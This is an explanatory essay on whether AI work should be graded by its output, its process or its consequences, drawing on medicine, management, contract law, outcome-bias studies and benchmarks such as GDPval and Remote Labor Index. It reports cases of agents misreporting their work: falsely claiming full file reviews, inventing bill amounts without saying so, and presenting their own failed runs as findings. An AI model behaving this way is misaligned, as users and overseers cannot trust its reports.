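# Grading final outputs versus the process of producing them when evaluating AI on professional tasks

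## What a grader can look at: process, output and consequences

Evaluators test artificial intelligence (AI) on professional tasks by giving a system work that an accountant, lawyer or engineer might do and grading how well it does that work. They use the results to estimate which work AI can take over, how fast it is improving and how it compares with people. Most evaluators grade the finished product. Some also grade how the system produced it, and this grade can differ from the one for the product.

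In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of texts that 41 language models had written for tasks drawn from a US government catalogue of occupations. Raters with experience of the work judged each text, not how the model had produced it. Mertens and colleagues accept that this may add measurement noise wherever a text is an imperfect guide to how well the model did the task, but they think it is unlikely to bias their estimates materially. Whether they are right depends on what kind of error arises when a grader sees only the output.

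### Forty leases

Suppose a company rents 40 shops and gives the lease files to a worker, who must return a table of the 40 termination dates. The worker could be a paralegal or an AI agent, which is a language model that can open files, run programs and take other actions on its own.

The *output* is what the worker hands in, here the table. The *process* is how the worker made it, especially whether they opened and read each lease. The *consequences* are what happens once the client uses the table, such as whether the client gives notice in time or misses a deadline and owes another year's rent.

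Any one of the process, output and consequences can be good when another is bad. A worker might read 36 leases, notice that they all run for ten years, and fill in the last four rows of the table by adding ten to the year of signing, without reading those leases. If they also run for ten years, the table will be correct despite the flawed process. Another worker might read every page but mistype a year. That mistake may do no harm if the landlord happens to write before the deadline, while a correct table may go unread until the deadline has passed.

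An evaluator wants to know the worker's *true performance*, which is how well the worker did the task by the standard the evaluator cares about. That standard can include the process. A client who plans to rely on the table wants dates that somebody looked up, and four lucky guesses would give the client little reason to send the same worker the next 400 leases. Since nobody can observe true performance directly, graders use a *proxy*, which is something they can measure in its place.

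### Why a grader rarely sees all three

The grader nearly always has the output but may not know whether it is right. To check a date, the grader must open the lease and find the clause, and checking all 40 means doing the job again, so graders sample. If 4 of the 40 rows are wrong and the grader checks 5 at random, the grader will find no errors about 57% of the time (36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36 ≈ 0.57). A grader who checks 10 rows will still miss all four errors 30% of the time. The grader has to check 21 rows, more than half the table, before the chance of finding no errors falls below 5%.

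A record of the process would make the search much shorter. If it shows that the worker never opened four of the files, the grader knows which four rows to check. The record is weaker evidence about the other 36, since a worker can open a lease without reading it, or read it and misunderstand it.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review, such as a billing service to audit for security problems or a collection of mathematical proofs to vet. Each set was small enough for every model to take in at once. The test of coverage was lenient, counting a file as touched if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Agents did not touch every file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and 80.4% of those incomplete runs ended in a report that misled the user, either by claiming a full review or by not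 mentioning the gap. Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. That ratio compares incomplete reviews with complete ones, so it reflects the effect of unread files more than the effect of the false claim. But a user with only the final report could not easily have told whether the review was complete.

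Consequences are even harder to observe. They can take years to appear and can depend on what other people do. A lease may have eight years to run, and by then the client may have hired a new property manager who double-checks everything. Most tests have no consequences to observe because no client is waiting for the work. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, raters instead scored each text by how a hypothetical manager would view it.

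### Noise and bias

Grading error comes in two kinds, and the five-row check can produce either. Suppose the grade is the percentage of sampled rows that are correct, and a table with four errors should get 90%. One grader draws two bad rows and gives it 60%, while another draws none and gives it 100%. Over many such tables, the average grade comes out at 90%. Error that averages out to zero over many tasks is called *noise*. It makes any single grade unreliable, but an evaluator can reduce its effect on an average by grading more work.

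Now suppose the grader uses the same five rows to pass or fail the whole table, and passes it if all five are correct. The client's standard is that every date must be right. A perfect table always passes, but a table with four errors also passes 57% of the time. The grader's only possible mistake is to pass a bad table, so its mistakes don't cancel out. Grading ten thousand such tables would give a very precise estimate of a pass rate that is still too high. This kind of error, which more data does not remove, is called *bias*.

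An inflated pass rate distorts a comparison between AI and human workers when one group's errors are harder to spot than the other's. If the agent and the paralegal each make four errors per table and the errors are equally hard to spot, the pass rate overrates both equally and the comparison still holds. But if the paralegal's errors are blank cells and the agent's are plausible dates, a grader who skims the table for anything odd will catch the paralegal's errors more often, and the agent will look better than it is.

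### Medicine, management and contracts

People debated what to grade long before they graded language models, and the best-known scheme comes from medicine. *Evaluating the quality of medical care* (Donabedian, 1966) reviewed the methods researchers used to judge doctors and hospitals, and sorted those methods by what they examined. *Structure* is the setting, including equipment, organisation and staff qualifications. *Process* is the care itself, for instance whether the doctor took a proper history, ordered the right tests and had grounds for the diagnosis. *Outcome* is what happens to the patient, such as recovery, restored function or survival.

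Donabedian's "outcome" corresponds to consequences in the lease example, though writers on AI often use the word for the finished output. Structure corresponds to the paralegal's diploma, or to an agent's scores on other tests. Structure is easy to observe, but Donabedian noted that its link to good care was often not well established.

Donabedian regarded outcomes as the ultimate check on the quality of care, but gave several reasons for not relying on them. Many things besides the doctor affect whether a patient recovers. Some outcomes take decades to appear. A high death rate may show that something is wrong without showing what or where. Outcomes also combine how much medicine can do for a condition with whether this doctor did it, which an examiner may want to judge separately. Judging the process addresses the doctor's part directly, though Donabedian thought the resulting estimates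 "less stable and less final".

The process was also hard to observe. Doctors in private practice kept sketchy records, so researchers mostly studied hospitals, and even there they could not always tell whether they were rating the care or the records. In one study of Michigan hospitals, interviews with the attending physicians added enough information to change the verdict in 12.6% of cases. Researchers could instead watch doctors directly, but doctors may practise differently when they know a colleague is watching.

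In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), the management scholar William Ouchi argued that a manager can monitor either what employees do or what results from it. He argued that which is feasible depends on how well the manager understands the steps that lead to a good result and how well the manager can measure the result.

| | Manager understands the steps | Manager does not understand the steps |
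|---|---|---|
| **Results are easy to measure** | Monitor either one (the Apollo moon programme) | Measure results (a women's fashion boutique) |
| **Results are hard to measure** | Watch behaviour (a tin-can plant) | Neither works (a research laboratory) |

A supervisor in the tin-can plant who sees every machine and worker follow the right steps knows the cans are good without inspecting them. Nobody can write down the steps that make a good fashion buyer, but the shop's managers can count sales, markdowns and profit. Apollo's managers could have used either method. They watched every step because even a single failure would have been too damaging to use as a lesson. Neither method works in the laboratory, since no rules lead reliably to discoveries and the value of a discovery may take fifty years to emerge. Ouchi thought an organisation in that position falls back on selecting people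 whose training has given them the right values, which in Donabedian's terms is judging by structure.

The lease task resembles the Apollo case in Ouchi's scheme. Anyone can list the steps, and a second reader can verify the dates, so the grader may choose between grading the process and grading the output based on cost and how much a missed deadline would hurt. A memo on whether the company should leave the high street is closer to the laboratory case. However, Ouchi's scheme doesn't separate outputs from consequences. The boutique's profits are consequences of the buyer's choices, but they also depend on the weather and the competition. A grader who had only the buyer's order list would find it much harder to judge the buyer's work.

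Courts meet the same distinction between output and process when a client complains that a contractor failed. *The Distinction between Obligations de Résultat and Obligations de Moyens* recounts how the French jurist Demogue separated two kinds of contractual duty early in the twentieth century. Under an *obligation de résultat* the contractor guarantees a specific result, while under an *obligation de moyens* the contractor promises only to take proper care. Many legal systems borrowed the idea, but the same article argues that it rests on a questionable abstraction, because an objective exchange between the parties makes either kind of promise enforceable.

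UNIDROIT (2004), an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules for international contracts, put a version of the distinction into its principles, and UNIDROIT (2016) kept the wording. In an example from its commentary, a distributor who promises 15,000 sales in a year and makes 13,000 has broken the contract, however hard the sales staff worked. A distributor who promises only best efforts has to do what a reasonable person of the same kind would do in the same circumstances, such as advertising and visiting customers, so a judge would have to look at the distributor's conduct to decide whether the contract was broken.

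When a contract is unclear about what a party owes, UNIDROIT asks the judge to consider, among other things, how risky the task is. A space agency whose past launches failed 22% of the time isn't assumed to guarantee that a satellite will reach orbit, but a seller who promises 20 tons of steel on 30 June must deliver it. Copying dates out of leases seems closer to delivering steel, so a client could fairly expect a correct table and not care how diligent the worker was. Advising on whether to renew a lease seems closer to launching a satellite. A careful adviser may be wrong and a careless one right, so the output alone is weak evidence of the quality of the work. Evaluators also judge what the worker owed when they decide what to grade, often without saying so.

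### Finished work with a trace attached

The question has become pressing for AI because agents now produce finished professional work, such as spreadsheets, reports and code changes, while earlier systems mostly answered questions. Agents also leave a record of their actions, called a *trace* or log. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues say that a full log contains the agent's instructions, each action it took and the result, and the final submission with its grade. Most agent benchmarks report only a pass or fail, although some prominent ones, including the programming benchmark SWE-Bench, have begun to publish the logs. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent can pass a bug-fixing task either by understanding the bug or by copying the fix from the project's own history.

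Most human work leaves no record except the product. A paralegal who hands in a table, for example, doesn't usually list the files they opened. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and agents carry out the same 16 tasks. To get the human records, the researchers had to build a tool that captured every keystroke and mouse action along with images of the screen, and hire 48 people to work while it ran. Human sessions averaged 5,831 raw actions, which software merged into 981. The agents averaged about 34 steps, each much larger. So even when human work is recorded, the record divides it into much smaller steps than an agent's record does. The people also know they are being recorded, which was Donabedian's worry about doctors.

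A trace can also leave out important parts of what an agent did. One agent in the study by Wang and colleagues could not read a set of scanned bills, so it invented plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. A grader could discover this only by comparing the numbers with the bills, which is a check of the output, or by noticing from the trace that the agent had never extracted any figures.

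The word "process" covers different things in this literature. *DeliverBench* (2026), a test in which agents complete projects in several stages, calculates its process score by averaging the grades for what the agent submitted after each stage. Those submissions are earlier outputs, and an agent can submit a good draft without having read the files it relies on. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which surveys 79 benchmarks, describes one that comes closer to grading the steps themselves by comparing an agent's actions with a list of events that must occur and a list of events that must not, and giving zero if any forbidden event happens. Many other benchmarks inspect only an answer, a file or the final state of a database. Xu and colleagues note that a correct answer does not establish that the operations behind it were correct.

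An agent can also score well on process and still give the wrong answer. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave three agents a research question about a motor race and scored each against a checklist of recommended steps. The agent with the highest score, 97 out of 100, gave the wrong answer because it made reasoning errors. Another answered correctly but scored 84, losing its points for adding up the final numbers itself instead of using the code tool the protocol required.

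## What an output stands in for, and what it leaves out

Which motor-race agent did the better work depends on what we mean by performance. Someone who wanted only that one answer would prefer the agent that got it right, but someone choosing an agent for the next hundred questions might hesitate to pick it.

### Doing the work and getting the result

Psychologists who study work have argued for decades about how to measure job performance, because employers can't tell whether a hiring test or training course works without such a measure. Early researchers looked for an "ultimate criterion" that would capture everything an employee contributes to the organisation's goals. Campbell and Wiernik (2015), in *The Modeling and Assessment of Work Performance*, write that no such measure exists. They describe a consensus, formed since the 1980s, that performance is what people do to further those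 goals, as distinct from the results of their actions.

What workers do should be separated from their results because results have other causes too. Sonnentag, Volmer and Spychala, in *Job Performance*, describe a car seller who presents a model superbly but sells few because demand is low, and a teacher who gives an excellent statistics lesson from which unmotivated students learn little. Campbell and Wiernik think people shouldn't be held responsible for causes outside their control, a concern economists share when they design incentive pay. In some jobs, those causes outweigh everything else. Campbell and Wiernik cite research in which mutual fund managers' results in one year appeared to have no relation to their results in the next.

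Other psychologists define performance more broadly. Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, include the outcomes that employees bring about as well as their actions, and Sonnentag and colleagues treat behaviour and outcome as two aspects of performance. A client might go further and say that only the product counts as performance, because they are paying for a table of dates and two identical tables are worth the same.

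These views disagree more about consequences than about outputs. Campbell and Wiernik accept a result as a measure of performance if it is almost entirely under the worker's control. The lease table nearly qualifies, since the worker decides what goes into each row. The client later giving notice in time does not qualify, because that is up to the client. But the table falls short where the worker guessed, because whether those rows are right depends on the landlord's habit of granting ten-year leases.

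The choice also depends on what the evaluator will do with the grade. Messick (1994), in *Alternative Modes of Assessment, Uniform Standards of Validity*, notes that examiners sometimes judge a performance in its own right, but more often use it to assess the knowledge or skill behind it. A client who needs only these 40 dates can judge the table alone. A client who plans to hand over 400 more leases is using the table to predict how well the worker will handle them. Suppose 85% of the new leases run for ten years, and the worker again reads nine in ten and assumes ten years for the rest. About six of the 40 unread leases will then have wrong dates, even though the first table was perfect.

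### Deficiency and contamination

SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from the American professional society for work psychologists, lists several ways a measure can fail to capture what it should, including *deficiency*, where it leaves out something that matters, and *contamination*, where it picks up something irrelevant.

Suppose the grade for the lease table is the percentage of correct dates. That grade is deficient if the client also needs to know which leases let the tenant leave early, because a worker who noticed those clauses scores no higher than one who missed them. It is also deficient if the client cares about confidentiality and the worker pasted the leases into a public website. The grade is contaminated if some workers received blurred scans and others clean ones, or if the grader accepts doubtful dates because the table is neat and the covering note is confident.

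SIOP also lists unequal units as a problem. In a percentage of correct rows, a date that is off by a day counts the same as one that is off by a decade, and going from 39 correct rows to 40 counts the same as going from 20 to 21. For a client who wants to stop checking the table, that last step may be worth more than all the others.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes the same two faults in educational tests under different names, and divides contamination into irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness. A history test with a lot of dense reading is irrelevantly difficult for poor readers who know the history. A test is irrelevantly easy when clues in the format give away the answer, or when a pupil already knows the passage. The run of ten-year leases is a clue of this kind, and an AI model trained on a test's answers would have the same advantage as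 a pupil who already knew the passage.

Messick warns that people will disagree about what is irrelevant. Skill in explaining mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of what American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power", which includes communication. The layout of the lease table matters if the table is going to the board, but not if the dates are going into a calendar program. Process grades have the same problem. The motor-race agent lost points for adding up numbers without the code tool, which was fair if the client needed a calculation that others could rerun, but contaminated the grade if the client only needed the right total.

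### The grader's limits, hidden defects and luck

A grade for the lease table can part from true performance at three points, and each calls for a different remedy.

Suppose one row gives a termination date of 31 June. Anyone who reads the row attentively can see that the date is wrong, so a grader who misses it was hurried, tired or careless. The grader's own limits cause this kind of grading error, and more time or a better grader will reduce it.

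Suppose a row gives the date 30 June 2031 when the lease gives 30 June 2032. Even a highly skilled grader cannot detect the mistake from the table alone. This is a *hidden defect*, like the amounts that an agent invented for bills it could not read. To find it, the grader needs the lease or some record of how the worker got the date.

A grader who compares all 40 rows with the leases will catch both mistakes but will still give full marks to the worker who guessed four rows correctly. Even a perfect check of the output cannot detect *luck*. A trace or another batch of leases with more varied terms could reveal it.

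If a blank row and a wrong row both score zero, a guess can only help. A worker who guesses when a file won't open will outscore an equally able worker who writes "file unreadable", and grading more tables won't average out the difference as it would random noise. Most clients would rather have the honest blank. The grader could deduct points for wrong dates, but when 85% of guesses are right, the deduction has to be almost six times the credit for a right date (0.85 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 5.7) before guessing stops raising the expected score.

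### When good and bad work look the same

Some outputs reveal almost nothing about how well the worker did the job. Suppose a company orders a security review of its billing software, and the reviewer reports finding no vulnerabilities. If the software is sound, a reviewer who tested it for three weeks and one who skimmed it for an hour can both truthfully report this. Smyth and colleagues could tell good reviews from bad because they had planted the defects, but a client doesn't know what defects the software has. Waiting doesn't help much either. A break-in next year would suggest that the reviewer missed something, but a year without one may only mean that nobody attacked.

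Economists call such services *credence goods*, a term from a 1973 article by Michael Darby and Edi Karni. A diner can judge a meal after eating it, but a patient whose appendix has been removed usually feels the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased, and so has to take the surgeon's word that the operation was necessary.

In a company audit, for example, an auditor examines the company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fairly stated. The opinion reads much the same after a thorough audit as after a poor one, because professional standards prescribe most of the wording and the great majority of large companies receive a favourable, or "clean", opinion. Some audit reports now also discuss the matters the auditor found hardest.

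A clean audit opinion reveals little about how careful the auditor was. Suppose 98 of every 100 sets of accounts are sound. A careless auditor who never checks them will give all 100 a clean opinion. A careful auditor who catches nine in ten of the bad ones will give a clean opinion to just over 98. If half of all auditors are careful, one clean opinion should lower a reader's estimate that this auditor was careful from 50% to about 49.5%. An opinion that correctly identifies a misstatement is far more informative, because the careless auditor would never have found it. The same is true of a security review that reports a real flaw. An inspector has to read the auditor's working papers, which record the process, to judge a clean opinion.

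### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Advice raises a different difficulty, because good advice can have bad consequences. Suppose an adviser studies rents and customer numbers and recommends renewing a shop's lease, and six months later the department store next door closes. If nobody could have foreseen the closure, it doesn't make the advice any worse, but people find it hard to ignore the outcome when they judge the advice.

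In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition that forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, the average difference was 0.70 points. It might have been larger if different students had rated each version, since many remembered their earlier answers and repeated them.

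Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to affect such ratings. Seven said no but showed the bias anyway. So did all four students who said they had ignored the outcome.

A physician might know more than the case description mentions, and then a death would be evidence of a mistake. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey ran an experiment with gambles, in which 40 students could assume that a fair roulette wheel decided the outcome and that the gambler knew nothing more than they did. In one case, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The outcome of the rejected option also affected their ratings. They rated taking the certain $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

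The bias extended to trust in the decision-maker. In another experiment, 111 students learned how a classmate had chosen between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them. A red card won them $20 each. One deck was half red, and the other was a mystery. Each student saw only wins or only losses. After two wins, 18 of 56 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. After two losses, 5 of 55 became more willing and 20 became less willing. In some versions, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched. Switching made more sense after a losing card, which suggested that the mystery deck had fewer red cards, yet students trusted the losing classmate less.

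Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. Their ratings of the decision averaged 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. The gap was 1.1 standard deviations when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. No group rated the decision without learning the outcome, so the results can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

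Their participants also differed from the original students on whether the outcome should count. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), their groups all averaged above 4. Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and even they gave higher ratings after a success. So most of the newer participants used the outcome and thought they should, whereas most of the students Baron and Hershey asked used it despite thinking they should not. The bias may not extend to every kind of judgement. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* tested whether chance outcomes change how ethical people think a decision was, and its main analysis did not find the effect.

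Graders of AI work seldom see its consequences, but they often have an answer key. A grader who knows that an agent's answer is wrong may judge its reasoning more harshly, much as the students judged the physician. Grading the reasoning before looking at the key would be safer.

The rule that most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants accepted is often sensible. Baron and Hershey had to tell people everything the decision-maker knew to make the outcome irrelevant. Evaluators rarely know that much, and when they don't, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. Baron and Hershey note that governments do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. They add that results are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew.

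How much an evaluator can learn from the results depends on how many there are. Suppose careful advisers are right 70% of the time and careless ones 50%, and an evaluator thinks a new adviser is equally likely to be either. One good result raises the chance the adviser is careful from 50% to 58%. Seven good results out of ten raise it to 69%, and 28 out of 40 raise it to 96%. This assumes the results are independent. If all 40 shops were in one town and its main employer closed, the 40 results would be closer to a single piece of evidence.

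### Performance and competence

An evaluator may also want to know what a worker can do, which may differ from what the worker did. Messick (1992), in *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments*, distinguishes assessing a performance itself from using it to assess competence. A paralegal who skipped four leases may be able to read them. An agent may be able to understand every clause in a lease but fail because it has no software for opening scanned pages.

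The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He argued that when a person and a machine behave differently, a constraint may be keeping one of them from showing what it knows. For example, image-recognition programs confidently name objects in patterns that look meaningless to people. The programs have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people who have to choose from the same list tend to pick the same label, so the programs may not see as differently from people as their answers suggest. Firestone recommended putting comparable constraints on both before drawing conclusions about their abilities.

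Effort causes a similar problem in studies of people. Campbell and Wiernik distinguish *typical* performance, what someone does on an ordinary day, from *maximum* performance, what they do when circumstances keep their attention and effort high. They report a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.42 between the two, where 0 would mean that one doesn't predict the other at all and 1 that it predicts it perfectly. A paralegal who knows that researchers are timing the work may be closer to their maximum, so a human baseline from such a test could overstate what an employer would get on an ordinary day.

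Whether competence or performance matters more depends on the decision. A company that wants its leases read this week should count the missing software against the agent. Someone forecasting what agents will do next year should probably not, since installing the software may take an afternoon. An empty row in the table could mean that the agent failed to open the file or failed to understand it, but a trace would usually show which.

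### Whether process matters for its own sake

So far, process has mattered as evidence of something else, such as whether the dates are right or what the worker will do next time. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that intelligence consists in attempting, failing and revising, and that the finished product is only a trace of that activity. On this view, a grader who looks only at outputs has not measured intelligence.

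Richardson and colleagues call two systems *weakly equivalent* if they produce the same outputs, regardless of how. Cognitive scientists have traditionally reserved "strong equivalence" for systems that also use the same step-by-step procedure built from the same basic operations. Richardson and colleagues rename that standard *hard equivalence* and set it aside, since a language model is unlikely to work like a brain and doesn't need to. Their own *strong equivalence* falls between the two and requires systems to share seven features of process, including trying and discarding alternatives, tolerating uncertainty, changing course when the material proves difficult, and deciding which problems are worth solving.

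To measure these features, Richardson and colleagues propose *process audits*, in which people and machines do the same tasks and graders score how they do them. One task would be a question that lacks the information needed to answer it, to see whether the solver notices. In another, someone would dispute the solver's answer halfway through, to see whether the solver engages with the objection or just gives in. They accept that a solver with a worse answer could score higher in such an audit.

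They have not yet run one, and they base their conclusion that no current type of agent frames its own problems on their own classification of how such systems are built. They cite an experiment by Rmus and colleagues, who gave thirty cognitive tasks to people and AI agents. Measures of process could distinguish the two even on tasks where they performed equally well. This supports the claim that different processes can produce equally good outputs, but it doesn't show that the difference matters to anyone who uses the outputs.

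A client could object that if the table is right, it doesn't matter whether whoever made it struggled, revised and grew along the way. A paralegal who makes mistakes and corrects them shouldn't get a better grade than one who reads every date correctly the first time and has nothing to revise. For this client, several of the seven features would distort the grade.

The objection is strongest for routine work that the client can check. It is weaker when a lease contains two conflicting termination dates. A worker who tolerates uncertainty will report the conflict, while one who rushes to an answer will pick a date, and the client wants to know which kind of worker it has hired. Even then, the client cares about the process because it affects what ends up in the table.

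An employer may also care about the process because people learn by doing the work. Richardson and colleagues describe a field experiment in which secondary-school students with unrestricted access to an AI tool solved more mathematics practice problems but, after losing access, scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A law firm that lets trainees hand their leases to an agent might get equally good tables this year but, in ten years, have fewer lawyers who can read a lease. Neither a grade for the table nor a trace of the agent's work would reveal that loss.

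## How outputs are graded

Most evaluators of professional work grade only what the worker hands in. They may compare it with a professional's version, score it against a list of criteria or run tests on it. The same work can pass under one method and fail under another.

### Blind comparison with a professional

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured how close AI models were to professional standards, using tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers, who worked with OpenAI, began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a *deliverable*, the finished work the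 professional produced. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the original deliverable with ones from AI models. The grader saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, ranked them and explained the ranking in writing. A comparison scored 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

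A model succeeds on a task if its deliverable wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original 2025 results, won or tied with 47.6% of its deliverables, and a later model reached about 74%.

These rates show whose work graders preferred, but not whether it was good enough to use. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the deliverables from OpenAI's GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. The experts rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic and 23% better than the human's. Most often, they judged the work usable but weaker. Similarly, a win doesn't show that the model's work was usable, because the human's work may have been poor.

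The 23% also shows how often graders disagree. Patwardhan and colleagues define agreement as the average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|, where H₁ and H₂ are two graders' scores for the same deliverable. Each pair of scores counts as 1 if both graders prefer the same deliverable, 0 if they prefer different ones, and 0.5 if only one declares a tie. On this measure, human graders averaged 70.8% agreement with each other, and an automated grader built on GPT-5 averaged 65.7% agreement with the humans.

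Two graders who guess by flipping coins will agree on half of all comparisons. If a model is so weak that each grader picks the human's work nine times in ten without looking, they will agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest this was partly because graders could more easily tell those models' work from a human's. They considered the usual statistics that correct for chance less suitable for scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, although versions for ordered scores exist. Without such a correction, it is hard to say how much of the 70.8% agreement reflects shared judgement.

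Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, adapted the GDPval tasks to rank models by Elo, a rating system from chess. In September 2026 it rated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means a grader would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Artificial Analysis also noticed that Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45. This difference in process might help explain the gap, but it can't be seen from the rating alone.

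### Whether a client would accept the work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test, using 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Most were past work bought from freelancers. Each project includes a client's brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The professionals spent a median of 11.5 hours on a project, and the average price was $633.

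The grader studies the brief, the files and both deliverables, knowing that the professional's is the reference. Within a fixed time, the grader gives the AI's work one of three ratings:

1. It is worse than the professional's, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall.

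The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects rated 2 or 3. Raters in Mertens and colleagues' study made a similar judgement when they scored texts by how a manager would view them.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed list of criteria for each project. They found that a deliverable, particularly in design, could satisfy the list and still fall below professional standards, so they switched to one overall judgement. They report that graders agreed more than 94% of the time. But when almost every project fails, agreement is high even by chance. Two graders who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree on about 95% of them, so the figure can't show whether graders would pick out the same few successes.

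In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects. This is the highest rate so far, although Anthropic has since released newer models. Better models probably explain only part of the increase. The agents also had better supporting software, including more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that reviewed each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out.

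The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human graders with an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades work. It adjusted the judge's threshold until the judge accepted about as much work from older models as people had. With newer models, the judge was far too generous:

| Model | Rate according to people | Rate according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

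The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track which ones are improving, but it could not show how often a client would accept their work.

One project shows why this kind of grading is hard. A client wanted a floor plan of a home and realistic pictures of its redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. A grader has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this. The Center for AI Safety thinks LLM judges miss such defects because they, like the agents they grade, are poor at operating the software.

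### Rubrics

A *rubric* breaks the judgement into smaller ones. *The AI Productivity Index*, or APEX (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025), uses rubrics to test models on the work of investment bankers, management consultants, corporate lawyers and primary care doctors. Experts in those jobs wrote 400 cases, each with a request, source documents and, on average, about 15 criteria. Each criterion is a specific statement about the response, and an LLM judge decides whether it is true. A model attempts each case eight times, and its score is the average percentage of criteria it meets. GPT-5 had the highest score in November 2025, at 67.0%.

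In a sample case, an investment firm is thinking of buying a European distributor of heating and cooling supplies and wants to know what it would earn under two scenarios. All ten criteria are numbers. One is that investors' annual return in the first scenario is 29.79%, and the judge accepts anything from 29.49% to 30.09%, so two judges should rarely disagree about it. But the ten numbers depend on each other, so a worker could lose most of the score through a single mistake. For example, payroll in the request grows by 7% a year instead of 5%, and a worker who overlooked this would probably get most of the numbers wrong. A worker who got all ten right would score 100% even if the explanation were unreadable.

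The score also depends on how the evaluator combines the criteria. Suppose a worker has a 90% chance of meeting each of 15 criteria, independently of the others. The worker will meet 90% of the criteria on average, but will meet all 15 only about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). Artificial Analysis counted how often a model met every criterion on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents. GPT-6 Astra met them all on 31% of attempts.

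The research organisation Epoch AI used rubrics to test whether AI could do its staff's jobs, in a series called the Epoch Automation Reports. It gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model made one attempt at each task, without human help.

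*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used rubrics whose items were the standards Epoch would apply to an employee. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. The paper still counted the tasks as failed, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

A score of 65% is worth less than it sounds, partly because the items a model misses may be the hard ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Meeting other items on the rubric could not make that finding valid. Someone at Epoch also has to find such mistakes before fixing them, and the score doesn't count that work.

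Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models have mastered makes the average a poor guide to how much of Epoch's work AI can do, because if Epoch keeps removing them, the average could stay the same while AI does more of the work.

Newer models tested in November 2026 also fell short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models produced work good enough for Epoch to accept from an employee, including the two that led Epoch's index of general capability.

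### Automated tests

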